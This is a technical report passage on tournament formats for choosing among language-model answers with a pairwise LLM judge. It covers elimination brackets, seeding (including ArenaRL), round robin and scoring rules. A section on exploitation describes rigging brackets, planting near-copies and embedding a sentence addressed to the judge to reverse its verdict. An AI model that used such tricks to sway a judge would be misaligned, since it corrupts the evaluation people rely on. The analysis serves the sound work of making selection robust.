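This sequential scan is also a form of single elimination, but with a lopsided bracket. With eight candidates, the first two each need seven wins, the third needs six, and the last needs only one. Suppose again that the best candidate wins each match with probability 0.9. If it enters first, it survives the scan with probability 0.9⁷ = 0.478. If it enters last, the probability is 0.9. The average over all eight positions is 0.647. In a balanced bracket, the best candidate needs three wins from any position and survives with probability 0.729.

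The difference grows with the number of candidates. With 64, the best candidate needs six wins in a balanced bracket and wins it with probability 0.531. In a scan, its average probability of winning is only 0.140, because a candidate that enters early must win dozens of comparisons.

A scan also does worse when several candidates may be correct. Let s be the probability that the current best is correct. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8 as before, each new match changes it to

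s′ = sp + q[s(1−p) + (1−s)p] = 0.62s + 0.24.

Starting from 0.3, a scan of eight candidates ends at 0.620, compared with 0.720 for the bracket. Adding more candidates can never raise the scan above 0.632, because every newcomer is a fresh sample with a 70% chance of being incorrect, and each incorrect newcomer has a 20% chance of replacing a correct current best. In a balanced bracket, the opponents in late rounds have also survived several matches, so they are more likely to be correct themselves, and losing to a correct opponent does no harm.

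Position bias is another problem, because the algorithm published by Srivastava and colleagues always shows the current best answer first and the newcomer second. A judge that leans towards the second answer would favour newcomers, and if it always picked the second answer, the algorithm would return the last candidate on the list. Shuffling the list randomises which candidate benefits but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Randomising the order of presentation in each match would stop the bias from always favouring the newcomer.

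A scan can stop at any time and return its current best answer. Chen and colleagues describe how a bracket can do nearly the same. The system runs a tournament with four candidates and keeps the winner. If time remains, it samples four new candidates, runs a second tournament, and compares the two winners. The result is the same as a bracket of eight. To keep the bracket balanced, the next batch needs eight candidates. If the system kept adding batches of four, the bracket would gradually turn into a scan.

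### A second chance

Double elimination sends candidates that have lost once to a second bracket, the losers' bracket. With eight candidates, it works as follows:

1. The first round of the main bracket has four matches. The four losers play two matches in the losers' bracket, which leaves two of them.
2. The second round of the main bracket produces two more losers. They meet the two survivors of the losers' bracket, and again two remain.
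3. These two play each other. The winner then meets the loser of the main bracket's last match.
4. The winner of the losers' bracket plays the unbeaten candidate in the final. If the unbeaten candidate loses, both have one loss and they play again.

In double elimination, the main bracket takes n−1 matches, the losers' bracket n−2, and the final one or two, for a total of 2n−2 or 2n−1. Counting losses gives the same total, since each match produces one loss. The n−1 eliminated candidates each lose twice, and the winner loses once or not at all. With eight candidates, the tournament takes at least six successive rounds instead of the three in single elimination, so the user waits longer even if all the matches in a round run at once.

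For this price, the format repairs random errors. Take the best of eight candidates again, with a 0.9 chance in each match, independent of the others. It can win in four ways:

| Path | Wins needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the main bracket | 3, then 1 of up to 2 finals | 0.722 |
| Loses in the first round | 4 in the losers' bracket, then 2 finals | 0.053 |
| Loses in the second round | 3 in the losers' bracket, then 2 finals | 0.053 |
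| Loses the last match of the main bracket | 1 in the losers' bracket, then 2 finals | 0.059 |

The total is 0.887, compared with 0.729 for single elimination. About 30% of the gain comes from the second final. Without it, the unbeaten candidate would be the only one without a second chance, and the total would be 0.840.

Persistent errors are harder to repair. In the earlier four-candidate example, the correct candidate A lost to D, met it again in the second bracket and was eliminated. With eight candidates, the layout can prevent that rematch. Suppose A still beats everyone except D, and D loses to everyone except A. If D beats A in the first round and loses in the second, D follows A into the losers' bracket. If D stays on the same side of the bracket, A meets it at once and is eliminated. Sports organisers usually avoid such early rematches by sending D to the opposite side of the losers'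 bracket. D then loses to another candidate and is eliminated, and A can still win.

Double elimination also changes which pairs the judge compares. *Double elimination formats for a 64-team FIFA World Cup* (2026) reports that second chances protect favourites from early exits and that matches are more evenly balanced, because teams with similar records meet. A pairwise judge is less accurate on balanced matches, so the calculation above, which uses a fixed 0.9 for every match, may overstate the benefit.

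Results from document search suggest that a second chance is most useful for finding the single best item. *BracketRank* (2026) compared several bracket structures on a standard search benchmark, using a language model to rank documents through contests between groups. Double elimination was the most accurate at choosing the top document, but single elimination best balanced ranking quality and efficiency.

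The extra matches in double elimination could instead be used to rank the candidates before the draw. Zhang and colleagues compared double elimination with a random draw to single elimination with a preliminary ranking, which keeps strong candidates apart in the early rounds. Both used 2n−2 comparisons, and single elimination with the ranking gave better results.

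## Seeding, and who can be made to win a bracket

Suppose a judge always gives the same verdicts on four candidates: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Each of the three possible brackets then has a different winner.

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |
| B–C and A–D | A–B | A |
| A–C and B–D | B–C | B |

Whichever candidate plays D in the first round wins the bracket. It beats D, and the match between the other two eliminates the only candidate that could have beaten it. Anyone who knows the verdicts and sets the bracket can therefore choose whether A, B or C wins. Setting the bracket or the order of matches for this purpose is called agenda manipulation.

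A knockout with n candidates has n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ different brackets, because there are n! ways to write the candidates along the bottom of the tree, and swapping the two sides of any of the n−1 matches doesn't change the bracket. That is 3 brackets for four candidates, 315 for eight and 638,512,875 for sixteen. For the 128 players at Wimbledon, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014) give a figure of about 2.3 × 10¹⁷⁷ in *Fixing a Balanced Knockout Tournament*.

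### Which candidates have a winning bracket

The tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some bracket makes a given player win. The simplest case is a Condorcet winner, which wins every bracket because no other candidate can beat it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) points out that a candidate that belongs to no cycle can win only if nobody beats it, so manipulation needs a cycle.

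*Cheating tournaments* (2010), a blog post on this research, explains that the winner of a balanced bracket of n candidates plays log₂ n matches, so it must also beat at least that many others. That means three wins for eight candidates and four for sixteen. In the table of verdicts at the start of the report, C and D had one win each, so neither could win a bracket of four, which takes two wins.

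A sequential scan, which keeps a current best and plays it against each newcomer, is easier to manipulate. A candidate can win under some order of play if a chain of wins leads from it to every other candidate. The candidates with this property form the top cycle, which is A, B and C in the opening example. An organiser can make A win by listing the candidates so that each beats the next (A, B, C, D) and playing them in reverse. Then C beats D, B beats C, and A beats B. Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, notes that a computer can find such a chain quickly. A favourite that enters last may need only one win, against the candidate that has beaten everyone else.

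No such simple test is known for balanced brackets, but Vassilevska Williams proved that several kinds of candidate always have a winning bracket. Two of the results concern a "king", a candidate that beats every other candidate either directly or through one intermediary. If F is a king and loses to G, then F beats someone who beats G. A winning bracket exists if any of these conditions holds:

- No candidate that beats the favourite has more wins than the favourite has.
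- The favourite is a king and beats at least n/2 candidates.
- For each candidate that beats the favourite, at least log₂ n of the candidates that the favourite beats also beat that one.

The proofs show how to construct the bracket. Roughly, the organiser matches the favourite against candidates it can beat, and uses other candidates the favourite can beat to eliminate the ones it can't. Any candidate with the highest Copeland score meets the first condition, so a round-robin winner can always win some bracket.

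The n/2 in the second condition can't be lowered. A counterexample has eight candidates, with a favourite F that beats X, Y and Z. The other four all beat F, Y and Z but lose to X. F is a king with three wins, one short of half, but no bracket makes it win. Only X or another of the four can eliminate one of the four, so any half of the bracket that contains some of them but not X is won by one of them, and F loses to all of them. For F to win, X and all four would have to be in the same half, which has only four places. In a scan, F could win by entering last, straight after X.

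Weaker candidates often have a winning bracket as well. *Rigging Tournament Brackets for Weaker Players* ranks the players by their number of wins and shows that if anyone beats the top player, some bracket makes the second player win. In a best-of-n system, if the judge consistently makes even one error against the strongest candidate, the organiser can therefore choose between at least two winners. Kim and colleagues extended the conditions, showing for example that a king can win if the candidates that beat it fall into groups that each meet a different condition.

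### How hard it is to find the bracket

Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009), in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments*, considered an organiser who knows the probability of each result and wants the bracket that gives one player the best chance of winning. Finding that bracket is NP-hard, even when every match is either certain or a coin flip, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Aziz and colleagues later settled a question that had been open for years by proving that it is also hard to decide whether a winning bracket exists when every result is certain.

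These results give little protection to a pool of eight or sixteen candidates. The proof by Aziz and colleagues turns a logic puzzle into a tournament that the favourite can win only if the puzzle has a solution. The tournament has more than 32 players for every variable in the puzzle, so even a ten-variable puzzle produces a bracket of 512 players.

With eight candidates, a program can try all 315 brackets. With sixteen, it can work up from small groups, recording the winner of every pair, then the possible winners of every group of four, every group of eight, and finally the whole pool. Each group of eight, for example, splits into two groups of four in 35 ways. The full calculation examines 462,465 splits, which takes an ordinary computer seconds.

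This method becomes impractical at 64 candidates, but many cases of that size are easy for other reasons. Aziz and colleagues give a fast method for tables that follow a strict ranking apart from a few upsets. A judge with few persistent errors would produce such a table. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) cites several papers showing that a winning bracket is usually easy to find when the results come from a random model.

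For a manipulator, information is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Knowing all the verdicts requires playing every possible match, which is four times as many as the bracket needs for eight candidates and eight times as many for sixteen. An honest operator who had all the verdicts would use them directly to pick a winner instead of choosing a bracket. Playing every match to choose a bracket makes sense only for someone who wants a particular result and also wants the selection to look like an ordinary knockout.

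### When the verdicts are noisy

Persistent errors by the judge make a bracket easier to rig, because they create cycles, which give more candidates a bracket they would win. But random errors make rigging less reliable, because matches may not go as planned.

Research on persistent errors often uses a model in which n players have a true order and each weaker player beats each stronger one with a small probability p. Vassilevska Williams showed that in large tournaments every player, even the weakest, is likely to have a bracket it would win once p is around √(ln n / n). Kim and colleagues lowered this to around (ln n)/n. The threshold can't be much lower, because the weakest player must beat log₂ n stronger players to win.

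The theorems hold only up to constant factors, so they don't give an exact threshold for eight candidates. If p is 0.15, roughly the middle of the error rates that Guan and Du measured, the weakest candidate gets at least the minimum number of wins in about 7% of pools of eight, 18% of pools of sixteen and 93% of pools of 64. Reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee that a winning bracket exists. Real judges also make fewer errors when one candidate is clearly worse, so these percentages are probably too high.

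To see the effect of random errors, suppose that each verdict in the opening example holds with probability 0.8 instead of always. The bracket that favours A starts it against D, while B plays C. A beats D with probability 0.8. In the final it meets B with probability 0.8 and beats it with probability 0.8, or meets C with probability 0.2 and beats it with probability 0.2. Its chance of winning the tournament is

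0.8 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.544.

In a randomly chosen bracket, A wins with probability 0.32. If each verdict holds with probability 0.65, the favourable bracket raises A's chance only from 0.293 to 0.354. A very consistent judge is therefore easier to exploit, provided that its verdicts contain a cycle.

### Who could exploit this in an AI system

The bracket usually just follows the order of the candidate list. Whoever writes or controls the code that orders the list can choose the bracket, and if the list isn't shuffled, anyone who controls the order of generation can predict the bracket.

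A generator can also influence the result by changing which candidates are in the pool, without altering the bracket. In the opening example, it could replace D with A′, a near-copy of A that gets the same verdicts.

| First round | Winner |
|---|---|
| A–A′ and B–C | A or A′ |
| A–B and A′–C | C |
| A′–B and A–C | C |

Under a random draw, C's chance of winning rises from one third to two thirds, and B can no longer win. The copy helps C, not A, because C beats both versions of A, and either version can eliminate B, the only candidate that beats C. Someone who wanted C to win could therefore add copies of A. Copying C would help B in the same way.

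Near-copies help one another when the judge's errors are random, because one can survive after another is eliminated. Several correct candidates had this advantage in the earlier calculation, and several copies of one wrong answer have it too. Such copies can appear without anyone planting them, whenever a model keeps making the same mistake. They also make the manipulator's calculation easier, because Aziz and colleagues found a fast way to count a player's winning brackets when the players fall into a few types and everyone of the same type gets the same results.

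Other research has studied near-copies in model rankings. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight clones to a simulated pool of eight agents generally increased the error in ranking the original eight. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a rule for public rankings where companies enter several similar models. Each company ranks its own models, and the rule caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company placed above it. This works without detecting copies, which a company could disguise with small changes. However, the rule requires several competing producers, and the candidates in best-of-n selection often all come from one model.

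*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) finds that near-copies among model-written answers can distort standard methods of learning from preferences. It presents this as one case and does not establish how common the problem is in practice.

No one appears to have published an experiment that deliberately rigged a bracket for a language-model judge. The closest evidence comes from Guan and Du, who changed the winner by adding a sixth judge that preferred concise solutions and giving it up to three votes, while the other judges had one each. With three votes, the average length of the chosen AIME solutions fell by 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.2. The number of correct answers on AIME and HMMT fell by at most three problems in any setting. Guan and Du present this as a feature for users, but it also shows that whoever writes the judge's instructions can influence the result without knowing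 any verdicts in advance.

*Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) lists bribery and deliberate losing, which change match results, alongside bracket fixing as the most studied ways to manipulate a knockout. *Bribery in Balanced Knockout Tournaments* (Konicki and Vassilevska Williams, 2019) reports that, in a standard model of match results, bribing a number of top players proportional to log n is enough to give any player a winning bracket. In best-of-n selection, the equivalent of a bribe would be anything that makes the judge reverse a verdict, such as a sentence addressed to the judge in a candidate answer.

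### How much seeding can gain

Seeding uses the same control over the bracket for a legitimate purpose. The system estimates each candidate's quality and arranges the bracket so that the candidates that seem strongest meet late.

The next table gives the probability of a correct winner among eight candidates, again with a match accuracy of 0.8. It adds the worst and best brackets to the earlier figures for a random draw.

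| Correct candidates among the eight | Worst bracket | Random draw | Best bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.741 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.952 |

The best bracket spreads the correct candidates out, and the worst pairs them so that they eliminate one another. Perfect seeding would gain at most four percentage points over a random draw, while the worst bracket loses nine to twelve points when there are two or more correct candidates. If only one candidate is correct, the bracket makes no difference.

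These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate against every incorrect candidate. If it makes persistent errors against some of them, seeding can have a much larger effect, sometimes a harmful one. In the opening example, a seeded bracket would match the top seed with the fourth seed, D. The candidate that starts against D always wins the bracket, so the estimate used to pick the top seed would also determine the winner.

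### ArenaRL

The most detailed test of seeding with a language-model judge comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published ArenaRL in January 2026. ArenaRL trains an agent by reinforcement learning on tasks that have no answer key, such as planning a trip. For each request, the agent writes a group of N answers, and a tournament ranks them. The training then makes the higher-ranked answers more likely. With eight answers, the procedure works as follows:

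1. The agent writes one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This answer is the anchor. The agent samples the other seven with more randomness, so that they differ.
2. The judge, Qwen3-Max, compares each of the seven with the anchor. It reads the reasoning, the use of tools and the final answer, and scores both candidates. It does this in both orders and adds the scores. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven matches.
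3. Sorting the eight scores gives the seeds, from 1 to 8.
4. The first round matches seed 1 with 8, seed 3 with 6, seed 4 with 5, and seed 2 with 7. The winners of the first two matches meet in one semi-final and the winners of the last two in the other. Seeds 1 and 2 can therefore meet only in the final.
5. The round in which an answer loses determines its rank, and scores from all its matches separate answers that lost in the same round. The winner receives a reward of 1, the last answer receives 0, and the rest are evenly spaced in between.

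The seeding takes seven matches and the bracket another seven. Since the judge reads each pair in both orders, that makes 28 judge calls.

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B with each of five formats, using groups of eight. They tested it on 250 travel requests, where two judge models compared its answers with those of a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained agent won, excluding ties.

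| Format used in training | Matches per group | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4 |
| Comparisons with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Seeded single elimination came within 0.4 points of round robin with half as many matches, and did better on two of the five kinds of travel task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeding filters out noise, but those two results may be chance, since each kind had only 50 test requests. Even across all 250 requests, a win rate near 32% has a standard error of about three points, and the table gives a single result for each format. Using the same requests for every format makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the smaller differences remain uncertain.

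Only single elimination used the anchor for seeding. The comparison didn't include single elimination with a random draw or double elimination with seeds, so it can't separate the effects of format and seeding. Group size had a larger effect than either. With seeded single elimination, going from eight answers to sixteen raised the win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. Two standard training methods that score each answer separately reached only 16.4% and 17.2%.

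The experiment also measured how well the agent performed after training, not how often the tournament picked the best answer. Training uses the whole ranking, which depends on the bracket more than the winner does. If the judge makes no errors, the best answer wins every bracket, but the second-best reaches the final only if it starts in the other half, which has a probability of 4/7 in a random draw. With a probability of 1/7, it meets the best answer in the first round and is eliminated. Its reward is then at most 0.43, instead of the 0.86 that matches its true rank. Seeding mostly prevents this, so it could improve training without improving the choice of a single answer.

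### The weakness of a single anchor

Seeding answers by comparing each with one anchor assumes that doing well against the anchor means doing well in general. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that comparisons with a fixed opponent can't give a reliable ranking when the judge's verdicts contain cycles.

In the opening example, the choice of anchor can decide who wins the tournament. Suppose that the answer that beats the anchor gets the highest score and D gets the lowest. If B is the anchor, A beats it, while C and D lose to it. A is then the top seed, starts against D and wins the tournament. If A is the anchor, C wins the tournament, and if C is the anchor, B does. A fixed seeding rule would therefore not stop someone who could choose the anchor from manipulating the result.

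Greedy decoding takes the choice of anchor away from the operator, but it doesn't ensure that the anchor is good. If the model's most likely answer contains a convincing mistake, correct candidates may lose to that answer and get low seeds.

*SEAL* (2026) seeds its bracket without an anchor. A cheap judge reads all the outputs together and sorts them into rough tiers, and the top tier is then spread across the bracket. The tournament ranks outputs on benchmarks that have become too easy to separate the best models. On four benchmarks, its ranking had correlations of 0.95, 0.83, 1.00 and 0.98 with a ranking based on comparing every pair. For FlatBrk, a variant that apparently uses a bracket without the tiers, the correlations were 0.93, 0.57, 0.93 and 0.83.

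Seeding may account for much of that difference, but scoring outputs one at a time was close behind on two of the benchmarks, at 0.95 and 0.81. The reference ranking also came from pairwise judging, so the test can't show whether seeding leads to more correct answers.

### What happened when Guan and Du redrew the bracket

Guan and Du tested unseeded brackets instead. For each problem, they drew five random brackets with the same eight candidates and recalculated the scores. The table shows the mean percentage of correct answers, along with the lowest and highest of the five results.

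| Task set | Candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Candidates from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 98.1 (97.3–99.3) | 82.7 (80.7–84.0) |
| HMMT | 55.3 (53.8–58.1) | 38.1 (36.6–40.9) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (49.0–50.3) | 15.3 (14.3–16.0) |
| Chess, legal last move | 98.3 (98.0–99.0) | 70.6 (68.7–71.3) |

The widest range is 4.3 points, on HMMT, which equals four of its 93 problems. Guan and Du also tested a chess task with no single right answer, where an engine scored the chosen move in pawns. For Gemini's candidates the mean score was 0.171 and the range was 0.133 to 0.206, which is large relative to the mean. For GPT-5.2's the mean was 2.05 and the range only 1.98 to 2.10.

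A steady overall score can hide many changes on individual problems. Suppose that on 30 of the 300 legal-move tasks the bracket decides whether the answer is correct, with an even chance either way. Good and bad draws would mostly cancel out, so the scores from five redraws would typically span about 2.1 points. The actual span for GPT-5.2 was 2.7 points, though some of that may come from the coin flips that settle tied votes. But someone who chose the bracket separately for each task could get all 30 right or all 30 wrong, a difference of ten points. The redraws show that a random draw usually has little effect on the overall score, but they don't show how much a deliberate choice of bracket could change it.

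Zhang and colleagues describe unseeded elimination formats as highly sensitive to the first pairings, which seems to contradict these results. This may be because Guan and Du needed only a correct winner, while Zhang and colleagues needed a good ranking of the whole group.

### Random draws and repeated brackets

Drawing the bracket at random after the candidates are complete prevents anyone from choosing it. A candidate's chance of winning is then the share of all possible brackets that it wins, which Aziz and colleagues suggest as a measure of its strength. The draw has to be random, which is easier to check if the system records the random seed. An operator who could see the result and draw again would still control the outcome.

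*Knockout LLM Assessment* draws new random pairs in every round. If the verdicts are fixed and there are no byes, each candidate's chance of winning is the same as in a single random bracket. The advantage of redrawing is that nobody can predict the later pairings.

Sports organisers often combine a random draw with seeding rules, such as keeping the top two players in opposite halves. These rules leave fewer brackets for a manipulator to choose from. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* finds that some conditions that guarantee a player a winning bracket no longer do so under these rules. But when the results come from a random model, every player is still likely to have a winning bracket, at about the same rate of upsets as without the rules.

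A random draw doesn't protect against near-copies, since the copy in the earlier example doubled C's chance under a random draw. Where final answers can be matched, as in mathematics, a system can group the candidates by answer and enter one from each group. However, a judge may reject a right answer if the solution chosen to represent it is badly written. Grouping also discards how many samples agreed on each answer, though the system could keep that information as a separate vote.

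A system can also play several random brackets and return the most frequent winner. In the table at the start of the report, the correct candidate A wins two of the three brackets and B wins the third, so enough repetitions would return A. In the cycle of A, B and C, each wins a third of the brackets, so repetition can't separate them. Repetition also doesn't help when the judge's persistent errors make an incorrect candidate win most brackets.

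If the errors are random, repeated brackets also average them out. In the earlier example of a lone correct candidate among eight, playing five brackets raises its chance of winning from 0.512 to about 0.78. This assumes that its opponents are equally strong, that the judge judges each match afresh, and that the system breaks ties at random.

Repeating the bracket takes fewer judge calls if the system stores each verdict and reuses it when the same two answers meet again, although any random error in that verdict is then reused too. A bracket of eight uses 7 of the 28 possible matches, and later brackets repeat some of them. Five random brackets need at most about 21 different matches on average, which is three quarters of a full round robin.

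## Round robin: comparing every pair

A round robin among n answers plays all n(n−1)/2 matches and eliminates no answers. No match depends on the result of another, so they can all run at the same time. A knockout bracket of sixteen answers must play four rounds in sequence. With enough computing capacity, a round robin of sixteen can therefore finish sooner than the bracket, although it needs 120 matches instead of 15.

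*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) uses a round robin in machine translation and traces the method to Llull's writings on elections from about 1274 to 1283. Its judge reads every pair in both orders, which takes 56 calls for eight candidates. In each call, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, while a tie leaves both scores unchanged. If the judge picks a different winner in each order, the points cancel out.

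### Rules for picking the winner

Once the table of verdicts is complete, the system needs a rule that turns it into one winner. Five are common:

- The Copeland score counts the matches a candidate wins. Where ties are possible, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, use wins minus losses.
- The average win rate is the share of its judge calls that a candidate wins, with a tie counting as half. With one call per match and no ties, it ranks the candidates exactly as the Copeland score does.
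- The rating-weighted win rate of Singh and colleagues, described earlier, gives more weight to results with a wide rating gap.
- The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength θ and assumes that i beats j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ−θⱼ)). A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely, and the strongest candidate wins.
- Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a curve of the same shape but update the ratings after each result. A candidate gains more points for an unexpected win than for an expected one.

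These rules can give different results from the same set of verdicts. In the example below, the judge compares each pair five times. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gap between its ratings is the same in all five calls of a match.

| Match | Calls won | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3–2 | 3 |
| A–C | 3–2 | 1 |
| A–D | 3–2 | 2 |
| B–C | 4–1 | 1 |
| B–D | 5–0 | 2 |
| C–D | 5–0 | 8 |

The first three rules give three different winners.

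| Candidate | Copeland score | Average win rate | Rating-weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | **0.73** | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0.53 | **0.86** |
| D | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A wins every match by a single call, so it is the Condorcet winner. B loses narrowly to A but does much better against C and D. C's high weighted score comes from one match, in which the judge rated it eight points above D, the weakest candidate. Singh and colleagues want confident verdicts to count most, but a judge may be most confident about the easiest comparisons. C's wide margin over D is little evidence of whether C is better than A.

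The Bradley–Terry model also ranks B first. When every pair has had the same number of calls, the model always ranks candidates in the same order as their average win rates, because the fitted strengths make each candidate's expected wins equal its actual wins, and a stronger candidate always has more expected wins. Here the model gives B about a 62% chance of beating A, even though A won three of their five calls.

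Elo adds a further complication because its result depends on the order in which it processes the matches. Yao and colleagues start every candidate at 1000 and change its rating by 400 × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. The final ratings are 821 for A, 1104 for B and 1075 for C, so B wins. Processing the same three verdicts in the order B beats C, C beats A, A beats B would make C the winner. Smaller updates, or averaging over many random orders, would weaken this effect.

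### Breaking ties

Ties are common in small pools. Four candidates play six matches, so if the leader has only two wins, at least one other candidate must also have two. A candidate can therefore have the highest Copeland score alone only by beating all three others. If every verdict were a coin flip, there would be a tie for first place half the time.

The simplest way to break a tie for first place is to pick one of the leaders at random. If only two are tied, their direct match can settle it, as it did for A in the table at the start of the report, but direct matches can't separate three leaders that beat each other in a cycle. If the judge gave several verdicts per match, average win rates can also break the tie without further calls. If the tied candidates are all correct, the choice among them doesn't matter to the user.

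### When every top scorer is correct

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves that if at least one candidate is correct and the judge picks the correct candidate in every match against an incorrect one, then every candidate with the highest Copeland score is correct.

To see why, suppose w candidates are incorrect and the rest are correct. Each correct candidate beats all w incorrect ones, so it has at least w wins. Each incorrect candidate loses to every correct one and can beat at most the other w − 1 incorrect ones, so it cannot have the top score. This holds even if the verdicts between two correct candidates, or between two incorrect ones, are arbitrary and full of cycles.

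A bracket would also return a correct candidate under this condition, since only another correct candidate could eliminate one. The round robin has an advantage once the judge makes mistakes, and extending the counting argument shows how many it can always tolerate. Let E be the number of matches in which an incorrect candidate beats a correct one. The correct candidates also play one another, so on average they have

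w + (c − 1)/2 − E/c

wins, and the best of them has at least that many. An incorrect candidate has at most w − 1 + E. The first number is larger whenever E is less than c/2.

If three of eight candidates are correct and the judge prefers an incorrect candidate to a correct one in only one pair, a round robin will still return a correct answer. A knockout bracket can return an incorrect one, because the correct candidate in that pair can eliminate the other two correct candidates and then lose the final to the incorrect one.

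The guarantee tolerates no judge errors when only one candidate is correct. Suppose that candidate wins each match with probability q, independently of the others, and that the incorrect candidates are evenly matched. In a pool of four, it wins all three matches with probability q³. It wins exactly two with probability 3q²(1−q), and then takes first place a third of the time if ties are broken at random. Its total chance of finishing first is q³ + q²(1−q) = q², the same as in a bracket of four, which needs half as many matches.

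With eight candidates and q = 0.8, a round robin returns the correct answer about 65% of the time, compared with 51% for a bracket. But it takes 28 matches, four times as many as the bracket, and 21 of them are between two incorrect candidates.

Hanneke and colleagues use the guarantee in a theory of how to train a judge from examples. If each candidate is correct with probability at least γ, a pool of (1/γ) ln(2/ε) candidates contains a correct one except with probability ε/2. The other ε/2 covers the chance that the judge gets any of the relevant matches wrong. For γ = 0.3 and a total failure rate of 10%, the pool has ten candidates, which form 45 pairs. Correct–incorrect pairs that the judge gets wrong can then make up only about 0.11% of all random pairs. If exactly 30% of candidates are correct, the judge must be about 99.7% accurate on correct–incorrect pairs. This condition is sufficient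 but not necessary, so a less accurate judge can still choose well, but the theorem doesn't show how well.

### A league with a few random opponents

Chen and colleagues, whose knockout theorems require the judge to beat chance on every correct–incorrect pair, also analyse a cheaper relative of the round robin, which they call a league. It works as follows:

1. The model writes n candidates.
2. For each candidate, the system draws K opponents at random from the rest of the pool. The same opponent can come up more than once.
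3. The judge compares the candidate with each opponent, using one independent call per comparison. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
4. The system returns the candidate with the highest average score.

This takes nK judge calls, all of which can run at once.

The league needs a different assumption from the knockout. A solution's true win rate is its average score against a fresh solution from the same model. Chen and colleagues assume that some correct solutions are "strong", meaning their true win rates are at least Δ higher than any incorrect solution's, and that the model writes a strong solution with probability at least p_cs > 0. Other correct solutions can be weak, and a strong one may consistently lose to a particular incorrect solution, as long as its average is high enough.

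Under this assumption, the probability of returning an incorrect answer is at most

(1 − p_cs)ⁿ + 2n · exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2n · exp(−(n−1)Δ²/8).

The first term covers pools that contain no strong correct solution. The second covers unlucky draws of opponents and random errors by the judge, which can make a candidate's score differ from its expected score against the whole pool. The third covers pools that are unrepresentative of what the model writes. If the errors covered by the second and third terms are each below Δ/4 for every candidate, every score is off by less than Δ/2, so an incorrect candidate can't overtake a strong correct one.

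The bound is far too loose to help choose n and K. Suppose a model writes only two different solutions, a correct one 30% of the time and an incorrect one otherwise, and the judge picks the correct one in 70% of calls, so Δ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The league bound guarantees a failure rate below 1% only with about 2,800 candidates and about 2,800 opponents each, which takes nearly eight million judge calls. The knockout bound gives the same guarantee with 18 candidates and about 1,500 calls.

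Δ can also be much smaller than you would expect from the judge's accuracy. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a correct answer A and an incorrect answer B are equally rare, and each beats a common wrong answer 90% of the time. Only the few comparisons in which the opponent is A or B help to tell them apart. If A and B each make up 5% of the model's answers and A beats B 70% of the time, Δ is 0.02. The required number of opponents grows with 1/Δ², so it is at least a hundred times larger than for Δ = 0.2.

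Chen and colleagues found that comparing each candidate with only a few opponents gave about the same accuracy as a full round robin. They ran a full round robin with 16 candidates per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B or a mixture of both. They then recalculated each candidate's win rate from a random subset of its 15 opponents. Accuracy rose with the number of opponents up to about four or five, then levelled off. If each match counts for both candidates, giving each candidate four or five opponents takes 32 or 40 matches instead of 120.

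Five matches per candidate could be enough here because each pair got four calls, and a rough ranking will do when several candidates are correct. With one call per match, a win rate from five matches would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.22 for evenly matched candidates. The overall accuracy also includes questions on which all 16 candidates are right or all are wrong, where the number of opponents makes no difference. Four or five opponents may therefore be too few when selection is hardest, such as when only one candidate is correct.

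### When candidates face different opponents

When each candidate faces only a few others, some get easier opponents. The average win rate doesn't account for this, but the Bradley–Terry model does. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which compares each candidate with four randomly chosen others, uses the model for this reason. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that a win against a strong opponent adds more to the Bradley–Terry score than a win against a weak one.

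Suppose X wins three of four matches against opponents of strength −1, and Y wins two of four against opponents of strength +1. X has the higher win rate, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks Y higher. In that model, a candidate that wins 75% of its matches is ln 3, or about 1.1, stronger than its opponents, so X's strength is about 0.1. Y wins half its matches, so it is as strong as its opponents and its strength is 1.

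The model gives no finite estimate of an undefeated candidate's strength, because raising that strength always makes the recorded verdicts more likely. Undefeated candidates are common in short schedules. For example, a candidate that wins each match with probability 0.8 will win all four matches in a four-match schedule about 41% of the time. Yao and colleagues add a small penalty for extreme strengths. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a similar correction and an extension, the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability.

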